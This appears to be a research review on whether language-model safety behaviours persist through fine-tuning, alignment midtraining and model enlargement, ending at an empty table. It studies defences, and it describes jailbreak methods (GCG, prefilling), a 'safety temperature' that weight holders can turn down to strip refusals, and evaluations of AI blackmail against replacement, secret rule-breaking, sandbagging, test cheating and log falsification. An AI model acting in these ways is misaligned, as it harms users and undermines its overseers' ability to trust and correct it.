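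Kim and colleagues counted an answer as safe if it contained any phrase from a list that included "I cannot", "illegal" and "Hello!". Harmful instructions with a warning that the act is illegal would therefore count as safe. As a check, they had GPT-4o rate the Dolly models' answers from 1 (safest) to 5. The average fell from 1.59 with the default settings to 1.34 with the best settings and 1.02 with weight averaging, so the improvement doesn't depend entirely on the list.

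On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get round refusals, the gains were smaller. Llama 2 gave unsafe answers 57.5% of the time after default training on Dolly, 48.9% with the best settings and 37.3% with averaging. Without the original model's rate, we cannot tell how much of the unsafe behaviour came from fine-tuning.

How weight averaging works is less clear than the results suggest. The formula in the paper is

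$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

where $\theta_t$ is the model's weights after update $t$ and $\bar\theta_t$ is the running average, which starts at the original weights. The 2.7% result comes from $\eta = 0.25$, according to the paper's comparison of different values. After five updates, the original weights would then make up only $0.25^5$, or about 0.1%, of the average. The average would stay within a fraction of an update of the latest weights and should behave almost exactly like an ordinary fine-tuned model. The reported effect is far too large for that, so the code probably held on to the original weights more firmly than the formula implies.

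If it did, the averaged model may have stayed safe partly by learning less. MT-Bench can't rule this out, because a chat model can already hold a conversation before fine-tuning. A model that learned nothing from Dolly could do well on both tests. Teaching the model facts or a skill that it lacked would be a better test.

### Rehearsing refusals

Replay, which worked well against ordinary forgetting, also helps preserve refusals. In 2023, Qi and colleagues mixed 500 safety examples into GPT-3.5's training on Alpaca, and the rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 19.7%. Using 1,000 examples did no better, at 22.1%, and both rates were well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

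Developers who fine-tune someone else's model rarely have its original safety data. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) uses the model to generate a substitute. The researchers prompt it to write requests on safety-related topics, have it answer them, and filter out repetitive or off-topic requests. A second model then checks the answers, and unsafe ones are rewritten to be safe. The resulting examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning data.

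They tried this on four models and five tasks, which covered mathematics, medicine, sentence completion and working out what a pronoun refers to. For comparison, they also tried two public safety datasets, AEGIS and BeaverTails. These are the percentages of harmful answers, averaged over the five tasks:

| Model | No safety data | Model's own data, revised | AEGIS | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
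| OLMo 2 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 14.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.28 | 0.58 | 3.62 | 31.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.41 | 10.70 | 11.78 | 42.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.54 | 13.68 | 12.81 | 43.42 |

In most cases the model's accuracy on its new task changed by less than a point, but Mistral's score on the pronoun task dropped from 82.4 to 73.1.

For Llama 3, very little of the improvement came from preserving what the model already did. Using the model's own answers unchanged gave a rate of 5.91%, almost the same as with no safety data. Removing the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 4.99%, while replacing them with safe ones lowered it to 0.58%. On WildJailbreak, the model gave harmful answers 10.5% of the time before any fine-tuning and less than 1% of the time after mathematics training with the revised data. It became safer than the original because it had more safety training.

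OLMo 2 is a better test of preservation because its developers published their safety data. Replaying that data gave a rate of 0.60%, while replaying the model's own unrevised answers gave 0.55%. A model that already refuses reliably can evidently write adequate replay data for itself, although safety data could make little difference here, since the rate was only 0.95% without any.

Adding more safety data sometimes made models less safe. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of safety data in Llama 3's mathematics training from 10% to 30%, harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. They suggest that the extra data adds noise, but don't test this. Adding safety data from BeaverTails also left three of the four models much less safe than adding none. Similarly, Marek and colleagues found that replaying another model's pretraining data caused more forgetting than no replay.

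### Limiting how the model changes

Developers can also restrict the weight updates directly. AsFT adds a penalty for moving the weights in any direction other than the alignment direction:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert C_\perp \Delta W\rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change in the weights, and $C_\perp$ removes the part of it that lies along the alignment direction. Suppose a model has two weights and the alignment direction is (1, 0). The penalty for an update of (0.3, 0.4) is then $\lambda \times 0.4^2 = 0.16\lambda$, because $C_\perp$ removes the 0.3.

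Across four tasks, AsFT reduced Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 35.5% to 6.9% and raised average accuracy from 63.1% to 65.6%. But Yang and colleagues had deliberately made a tenth of the training data harmful. In their one comparison using clean data, on sorting news articles by subject, the rate of harmful answers was 2.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.6% with AsFT. There was very little damage to prevent, so AsFT remains almost untested against the loss of safety that fine-tuning on harmless data can cause.

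Yang and colleagues' penalty on movement outside the alignment direction may also work for a simpler reason than the one they give. A model has billions of weights, so almost any update is nearly at right angles to any one direction. They found a cosine similarity of about 0.0006 between harmful updates and the alignment direction, and 0.008 for random ones. Their penalty therefore restricts nearly all learning, much like a general limit on the size of updates. Harmful answers stayed frequent when they penalised only movement along the alignment direction, but that penalty would restrict almost nothing.

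Kim and colleagues' results count against this simpler reading. In their tests, a plain penalty on large weight changes reduced unsafe answers only from 16.0% to 14.4% after training on Dolly, and did not reduce them after training on Alpaca. However, the two teams used different data and settings, so a comparison on the same harmless dataset would be more informative.

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, compared seven ways of teaching a model something new without changing its behaviour elsewhere, but they didn't measure refusals. In their first experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and tried to prevent emergent misalignment, in which the model also starts behaving badly on other subjects. They had about 300 examples of good behaviour to use for this.

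Simply mixing in those examples didn't help, and made general behaviour slightly worse. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task. A KL penalty on the good examples gave one of the best compromises, and preference training on pairs of good and bad answers did about as well. Safe LoRA, which adjusts updates using the same difference in weights as AsFT, did worse. Another method, designed to prevent catastrophic forgetting, did so poorly that Azarbal and colleagues left it out of their graphs.

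The KL result agrees with Marek and colleagues' work on ordinary forgetting, where the same kind of penalty outperformed next-word training on old text. In both cases, it matters how a developer uses the old examples as well as which ones they have.

### How far this is ordinary forgetting

The loss of refusals can reasonably be treated as a kind of catastrophic forgetting because it responds to remedies much as other forgetting does. Lower learning rates and replay reduce both. A penalty on weight changes did little to preserve refusals in Kim and colleagues' experiments, and a more refined version of the penalty did little to preserve the invented biographies that Zheng and colleagues studied. Kim and colleagues also tried A-GEM, a method from research on forgetting that blocks any update expected to raise the loss on stored examples. With safety data as the stored examples, it cut unsafe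 answers after training on Dolly from 16.0% to 0.6%, though the model's MT-Bench score fell from 4.5 to 3.8.

Adding refusals to the training data would help no matter what had weakened the model's refusals, so successful remedies don't prove that the causes are the same. In GR-SAP, the revised answers worked by teaching Llama 3 refusals it had never learned.

The likeness is weakest where new training teaches a habit that conflicts with the old behaviour. In their second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors. In some of these, a user proposed an answer and asked whether it was right. The user's answer was always correct, so the model always agreed. After training, the model was better at mathematics, but it also agreed more often with wrong answers, including ones about capital cities and medicine. Azarbal and colleagues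 counted only cases in which the model gave the right answer when asked directly, so it had learned to agree with users even when it could answer correctly.

Alpaca and Dolly could weaken refusals in the same way, because they contain thousands of requests and nearly all the answers comply. A model might learn from them to answer whatever people ask, without losing any of what it had learned about which requests are harmful. This would also fit Guo and colleagues' account of a broken route to refusal.

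A toy experiment in *Selective Generalization* shows that a model that has learned a new rule can look as if it has forgotten the old one. Azarbal and colleagues taught a model to name a colour for each combination of a word and a point. They then taught it different colours for words about positive emotions only. Accuracy on all other categories, such as animals and foods, fell to zero. If the model had lost the old rule, it would still have got some colours right by chance. The new rule gives the wrong colour for every word in the other categories, so a score of zero suggests that the model was applying it to everything.

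Adding examples for one word from another category corrected the answers for that word but usually few others. With five words from a category, the benefit began to spread to other words. It spread least when the five words were negative emotions, the category closest in meaning to the one that had been changed. If refusals behave similarly, a few safety examples about weapons might protect refusals about weapons but do little for refusals about fraud.

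## Whether alignment data used early in training still shows at the end

In the fine-tuning experiments, safety training came near the end, and a small amount of new training weakened its effects. A developer who enlarged a safety-trained model would add far more training afterwards, most of it unrelated to safety. Several groups have tested this order in models that stay the same size, by teaching a behaviour early, adding other training, and then measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

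### Documents about how AI systems behave

Pretraining text contains a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction about murderous computers to research papers on deception. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this writing affects models' behaviour by comparing models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text, a stage called midtraining.

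One model trained on ordinary text, and a second trained on the same text with nearly everything about AI removed. Two others trained on the ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, describing AI systems that face high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

Tice and colleagues measured misalignment with 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The misalignment rate is how often a model picks the bad action, averaged over four wordings and both orders of the options. Random guessing would score 50%, so a rate of 45% may reflect a lack of preference between the actions more than a preference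 for the bad one.

All the models then had the same post-training, which consisted of two passes through 2.15 million conversations followed by preference training. The table gives misalignment rates, in percent, for the 2,671 questions whose scenarios the synthetic documents covered. It includes models that were trained on the documents only late in training. The last column gives the rates with a system prompt (a standing instruction) that describes the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

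| Early training | Before post-training | After | After, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Bad AI, throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Bad AI, midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| Bad AI, last billion tokens | 73.5 | 45.7 | 42.6 |
| Good AI, throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Good AI, midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
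| Good AI, last billion tokens | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |

The documents about well-behaved AI clearly still had an effect after post-training, but post-training removed much of the difference between the models. The gap shrank from 73 points to 31 between the two models that were trained on documents only in the last billion tokens, and from 42 to 14 between the two that were trained on them throughout.

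All three models trained on text about well-behaved AI got worse during post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to their post-training safety data, which mainly trained the models to refuse dangerous or toxic requests, while the questions are about deception, power-seeking and similar conduct by the AI itself.

Unexpectedly, the model that read about badly behaved AI throughout did better after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. That may be right, but the models that got the same kind of documents later ended up worse than the ordinary one. Each condition had only one training run, so chance is hard to rule out.

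The documents about good AI may have worked partly because they were so close to the test, with about 2,800 of them for each of the 2,671 questions. To check this, Tice and colleagues held back another 1,503 questions, drawn from a textbook, and wrote no documents for them. On these questions, the rate after post-training, with no system prompt, was 9.6% for the model trained on the documents throughout and 29.2% for the ordinary model, so the effect extended to new scenarios. But it seems to depend on similar material, because fiction with kind and loyal AI characters worked much less well.

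Other training can produce similar rates. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two open models of about the same size that were not trained on these documents, scored 17.3% and 15.2% without a system prompt. Both are more capable and had more training, so the comparison is rough.

Training on documents about good AI lowered the average score on seven capability tests from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The model trained on them throughout lost 11 points each on easy science questions and everyday physical reasoning. Tice and colleagues call the loss minimal, which understates the drop on those two tests. Using documents about bad AI throughout also lowered the average, by three points, so the loss probably comes from adding a lot of synthetic text rather than from its moral content.

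### Reasoning training after the documents

Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Developers now rely heavily on this method to teach mathematics, programming and tool use. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, adds reinforcement learning. "Alignment midtraining" means training on documents about well-behaved AI between pretraining and the later stages.

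OpenAI started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. It trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AI (roughly 340 million tokens), another on the same number about bad AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning. OpenAI left out safety training, which could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents. The three models finished with similar scores on science questions and programming contests.

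On Tice and colleagues' two-choice questions, the models still ranked in the expected order. The model trained on documents about good AI did best, the one trained on neither set of documents came second, and the one trained on documents about bad AI did worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. OpenAI's introduction says the harm from the documents about bad AI tends to disappear with reasoning training, which is a stronger claim than these detailed results suggest.

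The documents made much less difference to ordinary conversation. OpenAI ran seven chat tests, including tests of deception in real ChatGPT conversations, willingness to remove safety checks, and compliance with the company's rules for its models. On five of them, the models trained on documents about good AI scored about the same as those trained on documents about bad AI. The good documents helped in a scenario that gives the model an incentive to blackmail someone who threatens to replace it. The bad documents gave better results on a test of concern for human well-being.

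In chat, the copies of the model trained on either set of documents behaved at least as well as the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that both sets made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, however the AI in them acted. Training a fourth copy on 340 million tokens about something else would have helped to test this, since any extra training might have had some effect. OpenAI also says the documents may have made the models better at noticing when they were being tested.

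The agentic tests, where the model carries out a task over many steps, came closest to realistic use. Some tested whether it would secretly break rules or underperform on purpose, and others used coding problems it could pass only by cheating. The model trained on documents about good AI did best on tests of collusion between agents and of falsifying logs, and worst on one that involved verifying long documents. Averaged over all the agentic tests, the three models did not differ significantly. The amount of reinforcement learning mattered more than the documents. Behaviour improved as this training went on in every chat test except blackmail.

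The two studies agree on which documents lead to more misalignment, but not on how large the effect is. The models most comparable to OpenAI's saw the documents only in midtraining. After post-training, their misalignment rates were 24% with documents about good AI, 35% with ordinary text and 45% with documents about bad AI. OpenAI found a smaller gap, but it used a more capable model, fewer documents, reinforcement learning and written reasoning before each answer, any of which could have shrunk the gap.

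They also differ on how much the result should reassure a developer. Tice and colleagues describe the method as a promising complement to post-training, while OpenAI presents its results as negative. Both can be right, because Tice and colleagues used only short multiple-choice tests. Their models were too weak for long agentic tasks. A developer can therefore expect documents like these to affect a model's answers to similar questions, even after a lot of reasoning training, but has little reason yet to expect better conduct when the model works on its own.

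### Safety labels in the pretraining text

Developers can have a model practise good behaviour throughout pretraining instead of describing that behaviour to it. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) split each pretraining document into segments of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to judge whether each one was safe. After every segment they inserted a short "reflection", a label that marks the text as safe or names the kind of harm in it. They put an end-of-document marker after each unsafe label, so the model learns to stop once it has written something harmful.

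They pretrained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages labelled this way, then fine-tuned it on conversations with the same labels in the answers. They also trained versions with labels in only one of the two stages, or in neither. All the fine-tuning included ordinary safety examples.

The table shows how often, in percent, two attacks made the models comply with harmful requests, according to a judge model. GCG automatically searches for a string of odd text that makes the model answer a harmful request when added to it. Prefilling supplies the first few characters of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. The first two columns use the same attack on different sets of requests.

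| Labels used in | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 21.2 | 35.7 | 64.2 |
| Pretraining only | 22.4 | 60.2 | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | 4.9 | 7.4 | 17.7 |
| Both | 2.9 | 1.6 | 7.5 |

The second row is the most relevant to whether early training lasts. Labels used only in pretraining gave no protection after fine-tuning, and on one set of requests the model did much worse than with no labels at all. Before fine-tuning, however, the labels had cut the success rate from 9.9% to 2.9% on a test where a pretrained model is given harmful text to continue.

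Ordinary fine-tuning must therefore have stopped the model from using what it had learned. Li and colleagues attribute this to the large difference between the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data. None of the answers in the fine-tuning conversations contained a label, so a model that imitates them learns to leave the labels out, even though nothing in the conversations indicated that the labels were wrong.

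Using the labels in both stages worked better than using them only in fine-tuning, so the early labels had a lasting effect. Both versions remained safe after further fine-tuning on mathematics problems. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned them on harmful examples instead, the version that had learned the labels only in fine-tuning quickly stopped using them, while the other kept using them for longer. Learning the labels earlier could explain this difference, but that version had also been trained on far more labelled text.

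This resistance depended on help from the developer. Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of the original labelled examples into the new training data and started each answer with the marker that opens a label. With both measures, harmful requests succeeded 0% of the time after mathematics training and 7% after harmful training. Without them, the rates were 20.75% and 79.5%. Someone who downloads the model and trains it privately has no reason to take either measure.

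### A benefit at four sizes

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 135 million, 360 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. At every size, attacks succeeded less often against models trained with labels in both stages than against models trained with labels only in fine-tuning or with no labels. Models with labels in both stages were also better at judging whether text was safe, although the gap narrowed as size increased.

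Li and colleagues trained each model separately, from random weights, on labelled text. The safety behaviour therefore recurred at each size without being carried over from a smaller model, so the experiment isn't evidence that the behaviour survives when a model is enlarged. The 1.7-billion-parameter model isn't an extended version of the 360-million-parameter model either, since it has only 24 layers and the smaller model has 32.

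The result is still useful to a developer willing to label the training text again for each new model. To find out whether the benefit carries over to a larger model, someone would have to enlarge the trained 360-million-parameter model, train it on a large amount of unlabelled text, and then attack it. Comparing it with a model grown the same way from one that had never seen the labels would show how much of its safety came from the small model's labelled training. Labels used only in pretraining failed, which suggests that the habit might not last long without labels in the later text.

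### A lasting disposition or an unopposed one

Suppose a model learns early in training to be honest, and is still honest after training on a trillion tokens of mathematics. Early training may have made its honesty hard to change, or its honesty may be easy to change but nothing in the mathematics trained the model to be less honest.

Both accounts predict that the behaviour survives unrelated training, but they differ on what happens when later training opposes it. If the behaviour reflects a lasting disposition, it should withstand at least a modest number of contrary examples, and should probably extend to situations that neither stage of training covered. If it survived only because nothing opposed it, it should disappear soon after the contrary examples start.

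Tice and colleagues ran one follow-up of each kind. In the first, they trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions, and misalignment rates stayed close to their earlier levels. They take this as evidence that the early documents have a robust effect that lasts, rather than models reverting as Ji and colleagues' theory of elastic alignment would predict. But Python and quiz questions give a model no reason to deceive people, so the disposition could have survived because nothing in this training opposed it. The model trained on ordinary text also kept its much higher misalignment rate.

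In the second, they fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All the models began to behave badly on unrelated subjects, and no kind of early training consistently protected against this. This result supports the second account, but the test was severe because every example in the new data was harmful.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used a much milder push. They wrote documents about an invented world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. Some clerks follow a charter that favours qualified crews with the fewest voyages that year and has no rule about price. Others choose the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about one kind of clerk or the other, then on general conversations, and finally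 on 8,192 examples of assigning crews.

In all of these examples, the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples did not show which principle to follow. Baines and colleagues then tested the models on cases where the two principles conflicted. The model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

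They then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite principle. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking in the other model fell from 92% to 46%. The same weakness appeared in smaller models and with different amounts of early training.

The 2% makes this look more extreme than it is, because those 164 examples were the only ones that distinguished between the principles. Suppose early training leaves a model favouring the charter by odds of nine to one. The ambiguous examples fit both principles equally well, so they leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. If each of the others shifts the odds by only 5%, the result is

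$$9 \times 0.95^{164} \approx 0.002$$

or about 500 to one against the charter. Gradient descent doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the calculation shows why a small, consistent push can outweigh a strong starting preference. What counts is how much of the later training bears on the behaviour and in which direction, and the total amount of later training says little about that.

The model could still recite the charter's clauses, and its answers expressed a preference for rules over profit about as often as those of the model that actually followed the rules. This resembles the invented biographies, where facts stayed in the weights after the model stopped using them. Interviews alone can therefore be misleading, since a developer who only asked the two models about their principles would have noticed almost no difference.

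An unopposed disposition can still usefully determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in a simpler case in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They fine-tuned two models on identical data about which cheeses to prefer, after one had read documents explaining such preferences by a concern for affordability and the other had read documents explaining them by loyalty to America. Each model then applied its own principle more widely. Most safety examples are ambiguous in a similar way, since a model might refuse a request because fulfilling it would hurt someone or merely because the request resembles others it has learned to refuse.

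The evidence is mixed on whether the effects of early training extend to situations the training examples don't cover. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's rules out of the job examples but included both in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed these rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated text. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone applying them.

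In a second invented setting, models read about a fictional "Python 4" and were then trained on examples that used four of its rules. As training continued, they followed four other rules, which the examples left out, less often. Nothing in the setup was meant to contradict those rules. As with the missing safety labels, leaving a behaviour out of the examples may be enough to weaken it, even without direct opposition.

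Reinforcement learning causes a similar difficulty. Baines and colleagues trained another Gemma model on the ambiguous version of the clerk's job, without letting it reason first. After ordinary fine-tuning, documents about the charter had raised charter-following by 34% over a control, but after reinforcement learning the difference was only 8%. Following the charter and pursuing profit earned the same reward, but the model may have settled on picking the cheapest crew because that rule is much simpler. When the model could reason, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew.

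These tasks are artificial, and Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once. They also cite a study by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic in which training on documents about a model's constitution improved its behaviour on agentic tests. The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning, so the effects of early training can evidently last in some pipelines. But the second account explains more of the results, provided that "pushing against" a behaviour includes rewarding an easier alternative or showing the model thousands of examples without it. Capability training could do either without including any harmful answers.

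## Safety behaviour in models that were enlarged after training

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether refusals survive when a model is enlarged and trained further. For such a test, an experimenter would take a chat model that refuses harmful requests, add parameters without changing its outputs, train it on something unrelated to safety, and count its refusals before and after. Five topic searches of the preprint server arXiv found no such test, even among papers on converting ordinary models into mixtures of experts. The searches did not cover news, forums or company websites, so a test may exist elsewhere.

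Two studies come close to testing whether safety behaviour survives when a model is enlarged and trained further. One enlarged safety-trained models and measured their safety, but most of the training that followed was also safety training. The other trained an enlarged chat model on mathematics and code, but reports no safety test.

### Adding safety experts to a chat model

In *UpSafe°C*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) enlarged several chat models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first trained a simple classifier on each layer's output to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and picked the three layers where it worked best. In each of these layers, they kept the original MLP and added three copies of it as "safety experts", along with a router that chooses two of the four MLPs for each token. The Llama model grew from 8.03 to 9.62 billion parameters.

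Although the paper doesn't mention it, this kind of growth preserves the model's outputs, because the router's two weights add up to 1 and the copies of the MLP start out identical. For example, if the original MLP outputs 6 and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the result is $0.7 \times 6 + 0.3 \times 6 = 6$.

Sun and colleagues then froze the original weights and trained the safety experts and routers on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers. In a second stage, they added 915 harmless requests and trained only the routers, so that the routers would send harmful prompts to the safety experts and other prompts to the original MLP. The table gives results for the Llama model. GPT-4o gave each answer one of five harm ratings, and the first three columns show the percentage of answers that did not get the worst rating.

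| Version | Direct harmful requests | Toxic user conversations | Jailbreak prompts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 63.2 | 65.2 | 71.2 |
| LoRA on the same safety data | 99.4 | 62.2 | 77.6 | 63.8 |
| Enlarged | 100 | 79.7 | 90.8 | 71.2 |

The enlarged model was safer than the original, as expected after more safety training. This shows that added parameters can learn safety behaviour well, but not whether the original behaviour would have survived other training. The scores count an answer with the second-worst harm rating as safe, so they aren't refusal rates.

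A follow-up experiment comes closer to testing whether safety behaviour survives further training. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, which made up a tenth of the data. In the enlarged model, they froze the safety experts and routers and trained the original parameters, the reverse of the usual practice when a model is enlarged. The enlarged model's safety score on jailbreak prompts fell from 90.8 to 76.8, while the LoRA version's fell from 77.6 to 33.6. The enlarged model also learned more mathematics, so learning less from the fine-tuning doesn't explain why it stayed safer. When the researchers used another model to filter the training data, the enlarged model's safety score fell only to 83.0.

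But the model learned most of the safety behaviour that lasted after it was enlarged, in parts that were then frozen. Sun and colleagues don't report what happens when the safety experts are also trained, or when the original Llama model gets the same mathematics training without extra safety training. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit came from freezing, the added parameters, or better safety training at the start.

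The safety experts and routers hadn't changed, so the 14-point loss must have come from changes to the parameters around them. Freezing the parts of a model that learned a safety behaviour evidently doesn't guarantee that the behaviour survives.

Safety that depends on added parts is also easy to remove. The routers have an adjustable setting, the "safety temperature", which anyone who has the weights could turn down. At zero, the model behaves like the original. In one example, a reasoning model enlarged the same way described a software exploit in detail at 0.1 and refused at 1.0.

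### An enlarged chat model trained on mathematics

Wei, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Control LLM*, had nearly everything a direct test needs except the safety measurements. They also started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had plenty of safety behaviour to lose, judging by the first row of the table above. They copied some of its layers, froze the originals, and trained the copies on about 13 million mathematics problems. Each copy runs beside its original, and the model mixes their outputs:

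$$h = (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{new}}$$

At first the two outputs are equal, so the mixture is the same for any $\alpha$. If training later moves the copy's output from 5 to 9 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the mixture moves from 5 to 7. An extra term in the loss penalises the gap between the two outputs.

The next table compares this method with three others. Full training changes all the weights. Partial training changes eight existing layers without copying them. "Added layers" is LLaMA Pro's method, in which the new layers are placed on top of old ones and initially output zero. The general average covers MMLU and three other tests of knowledge and reasoning.

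| Method | Mathematics | General average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.1 | 60.5 | 72.4 |
| Full training | 63.9 | 16.5 | 7.3 |
| Partial training | 61.8 | 29.3 | 25.7 |
| Added layers | 61.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| Parallel copies | 63.2 | 57.2 | 68.1 |

The comparison between partial training and added layers is especially useful because the two models learned the same amount of mathematics. The model with added layers kept far more general ability. When Wei and colleagues trained on code instead, the model with added layers still kept more, but the gap was smaller, with a general average of 54.2 against 48.3. These results are better evidence that growth itself helps than the similar comparison in *ADEPT*, where one row of results seemed to be a mistake.

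Some of the loss is probably shallow, since the fully trained model's MMLU score is far below what guessing would give.

The benchmarks that Wei and colleagues list cover mathematics, code, Chinese and general ability, but not responses to harmful requests. They have released their code and models trained on public data, so another researcher could do much of this testing without training a model. Giving the same harmful requests to the original Llama model and the enlarged mathematics model would show whether the enlarged one still refuses. To judge the effect of enlargement fairly, the researcher would also need a fixed-size model with the same mathematics training.

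### When released models learned to refuse

Released models built by growth offer little evidence, because their developers generally enlarged a pretrained model first and taught it to follow instructions afterwards.

Any refusals in LLaMA Pro-Instruct come from training that followed its enlargement. Its developers enlarged LLaMA2-7B, which had no safety training, rather than the chat version, which did. They then trained the enlarged model on code and mathematics, and finally on instructions. To see what the code and mathematics training had contributed, they also trained the original LLaMA2-7B on the same instructions. *LLAMA PRO* reports that the enlarged model did better on every task they compared, but this is evidence about coding and mathematics rather than safety.

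SOLAR 10.7B's developers also enlarged the model first, by stacking layers, and later fine-tuned it to produce the chat version, SOLAR 10.7B-Instruct. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) describes the usual recipe as stacking followed by training all the layers. Even if the starting model had been safety-trained, SOLAR would have been a poor test of whether safety behaviour survives, because stacking changes the outputs before training resumes. An experimenter would have to measure refusals immediately after stacking to distinguish damage caused by stacking from damage caused by the later training.

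*SIA* (2026) describes a more recent example, a model for online shopping searches. The model's developers inserted layers that initially pass their input through unchanged, and trained the old weights at a lower learning rate than the new ones to protect general abilities. The name stands for "Synthesize-Inject-Align", which suggests that alignment came after the enlargement and the training on shopping data.

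Developers usually build mixtures of experts in the same order. *Upcycling Instruction Tuning from Dense to Mixture-of-Experts via Parameter Merging* (2024) describes the standard approach, in which developers copy a model's MLPs and then train the enlarged model on up to a trillion tokens, or on about five million instructions if they update only a few parameters. After that much instruction data, a refusal could easily have been learned during this training rather than inherited from the original model.

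*LLaMA-MoE v2* (2024) presents a model built from an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-3 8B, which its developers describe as the first attempt of this kind. But they divided the existing parameters into experts instead of adding more, then used further instruction training to recover the performance lost in the conversion. A model could also relearn refusals during such training if the data contained any.

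*MoE-RBench* (2024) found that mixing 500 safety examples into Alpaca reduced harmful answers more in mixtures of experts than in ordinary models. A developer who adds a small amount of safety data after conversion could therefore hide a large loss of safety behaviour without noticing it.

It makes sense to do refusal training last, since later training tends to weaken refusals. But with that order, tests of newly released models probably won't show whether safety behaviour survives enlargement. Someone would have to test an enlarged model before its final safety training.

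### Whether a chosen representation persists

An informal experiment posted on an internet forum tests more directly whether learned behaviour survives when a model is enlarged. The experimenter trained a small transformer to evaluate positions and choose moves in Domineering, a board game in which one player places dominoes vertically and the other horizontally. The transformer also had to estimate, for each of 16 regions of the board, how many more vertical moves than horizontal ones were available.

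The experimenter then copied this network into the first three layers of a larger one. New attention heads and neurons in those layers had output weights of zero, so the three layers initially computed what they had before. The layers above them were new and had random weights, so enlarging the network did not preserve its final output. The experimenter trained the larger network only on playing the game, and no longer on counting moves.

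To test whether the counts were still there, the experimenter fitted a linear formula that predicted them from the third layer's output. The formula explained about 33% of the variation on average, compared with about 28% for large networks that had started from random weights. Each figure comes from three runs.

The small network had represented the counts strongly, so most of that representation had been lost, even though the counts are plausibly useful for playing the game. The five-point difference was also still shrinking when training ended. One extrapolation levelled off at about four points and another fell to zero, and the experimenter considered both plausible.

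Refusals might do worse, since mathematics training doesn't reward keeping them. But the comparison is loose, because the network could have kept the information in a form that a linear formula misses, or moved it to another layer. A model can also keep a behaviour while changing how it computes it. The experiment left the copied weights free to change, and the network was very small by current standards.

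### Distilling safety into larger models

Distillation from a smaller model can make a larger one safer. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (October 2026), Shang, Zhang and colleagues used SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, as the teacher. Its developers had built safety into its pretraining by rewriting risky web pages as safe text, refusals or educational articles. The students were ordinary pretrained models with 1.7, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

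Each student wrote its own continuations of prompts from the teacher's safety data. At every token, the teacher supplied the probabilities it would have given, and training moved the student's probabilities towards them. The student also trained on ordinary conversations and safety examples, to preserve its general abilities:

$$L = 0.7\,L_{\text{teacher}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{chat}}$$

For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the students only on the conversations and safety examples. They then fine-tuned every model on harmless mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over four test sets.

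| Model | Safety method | Before mathematics | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
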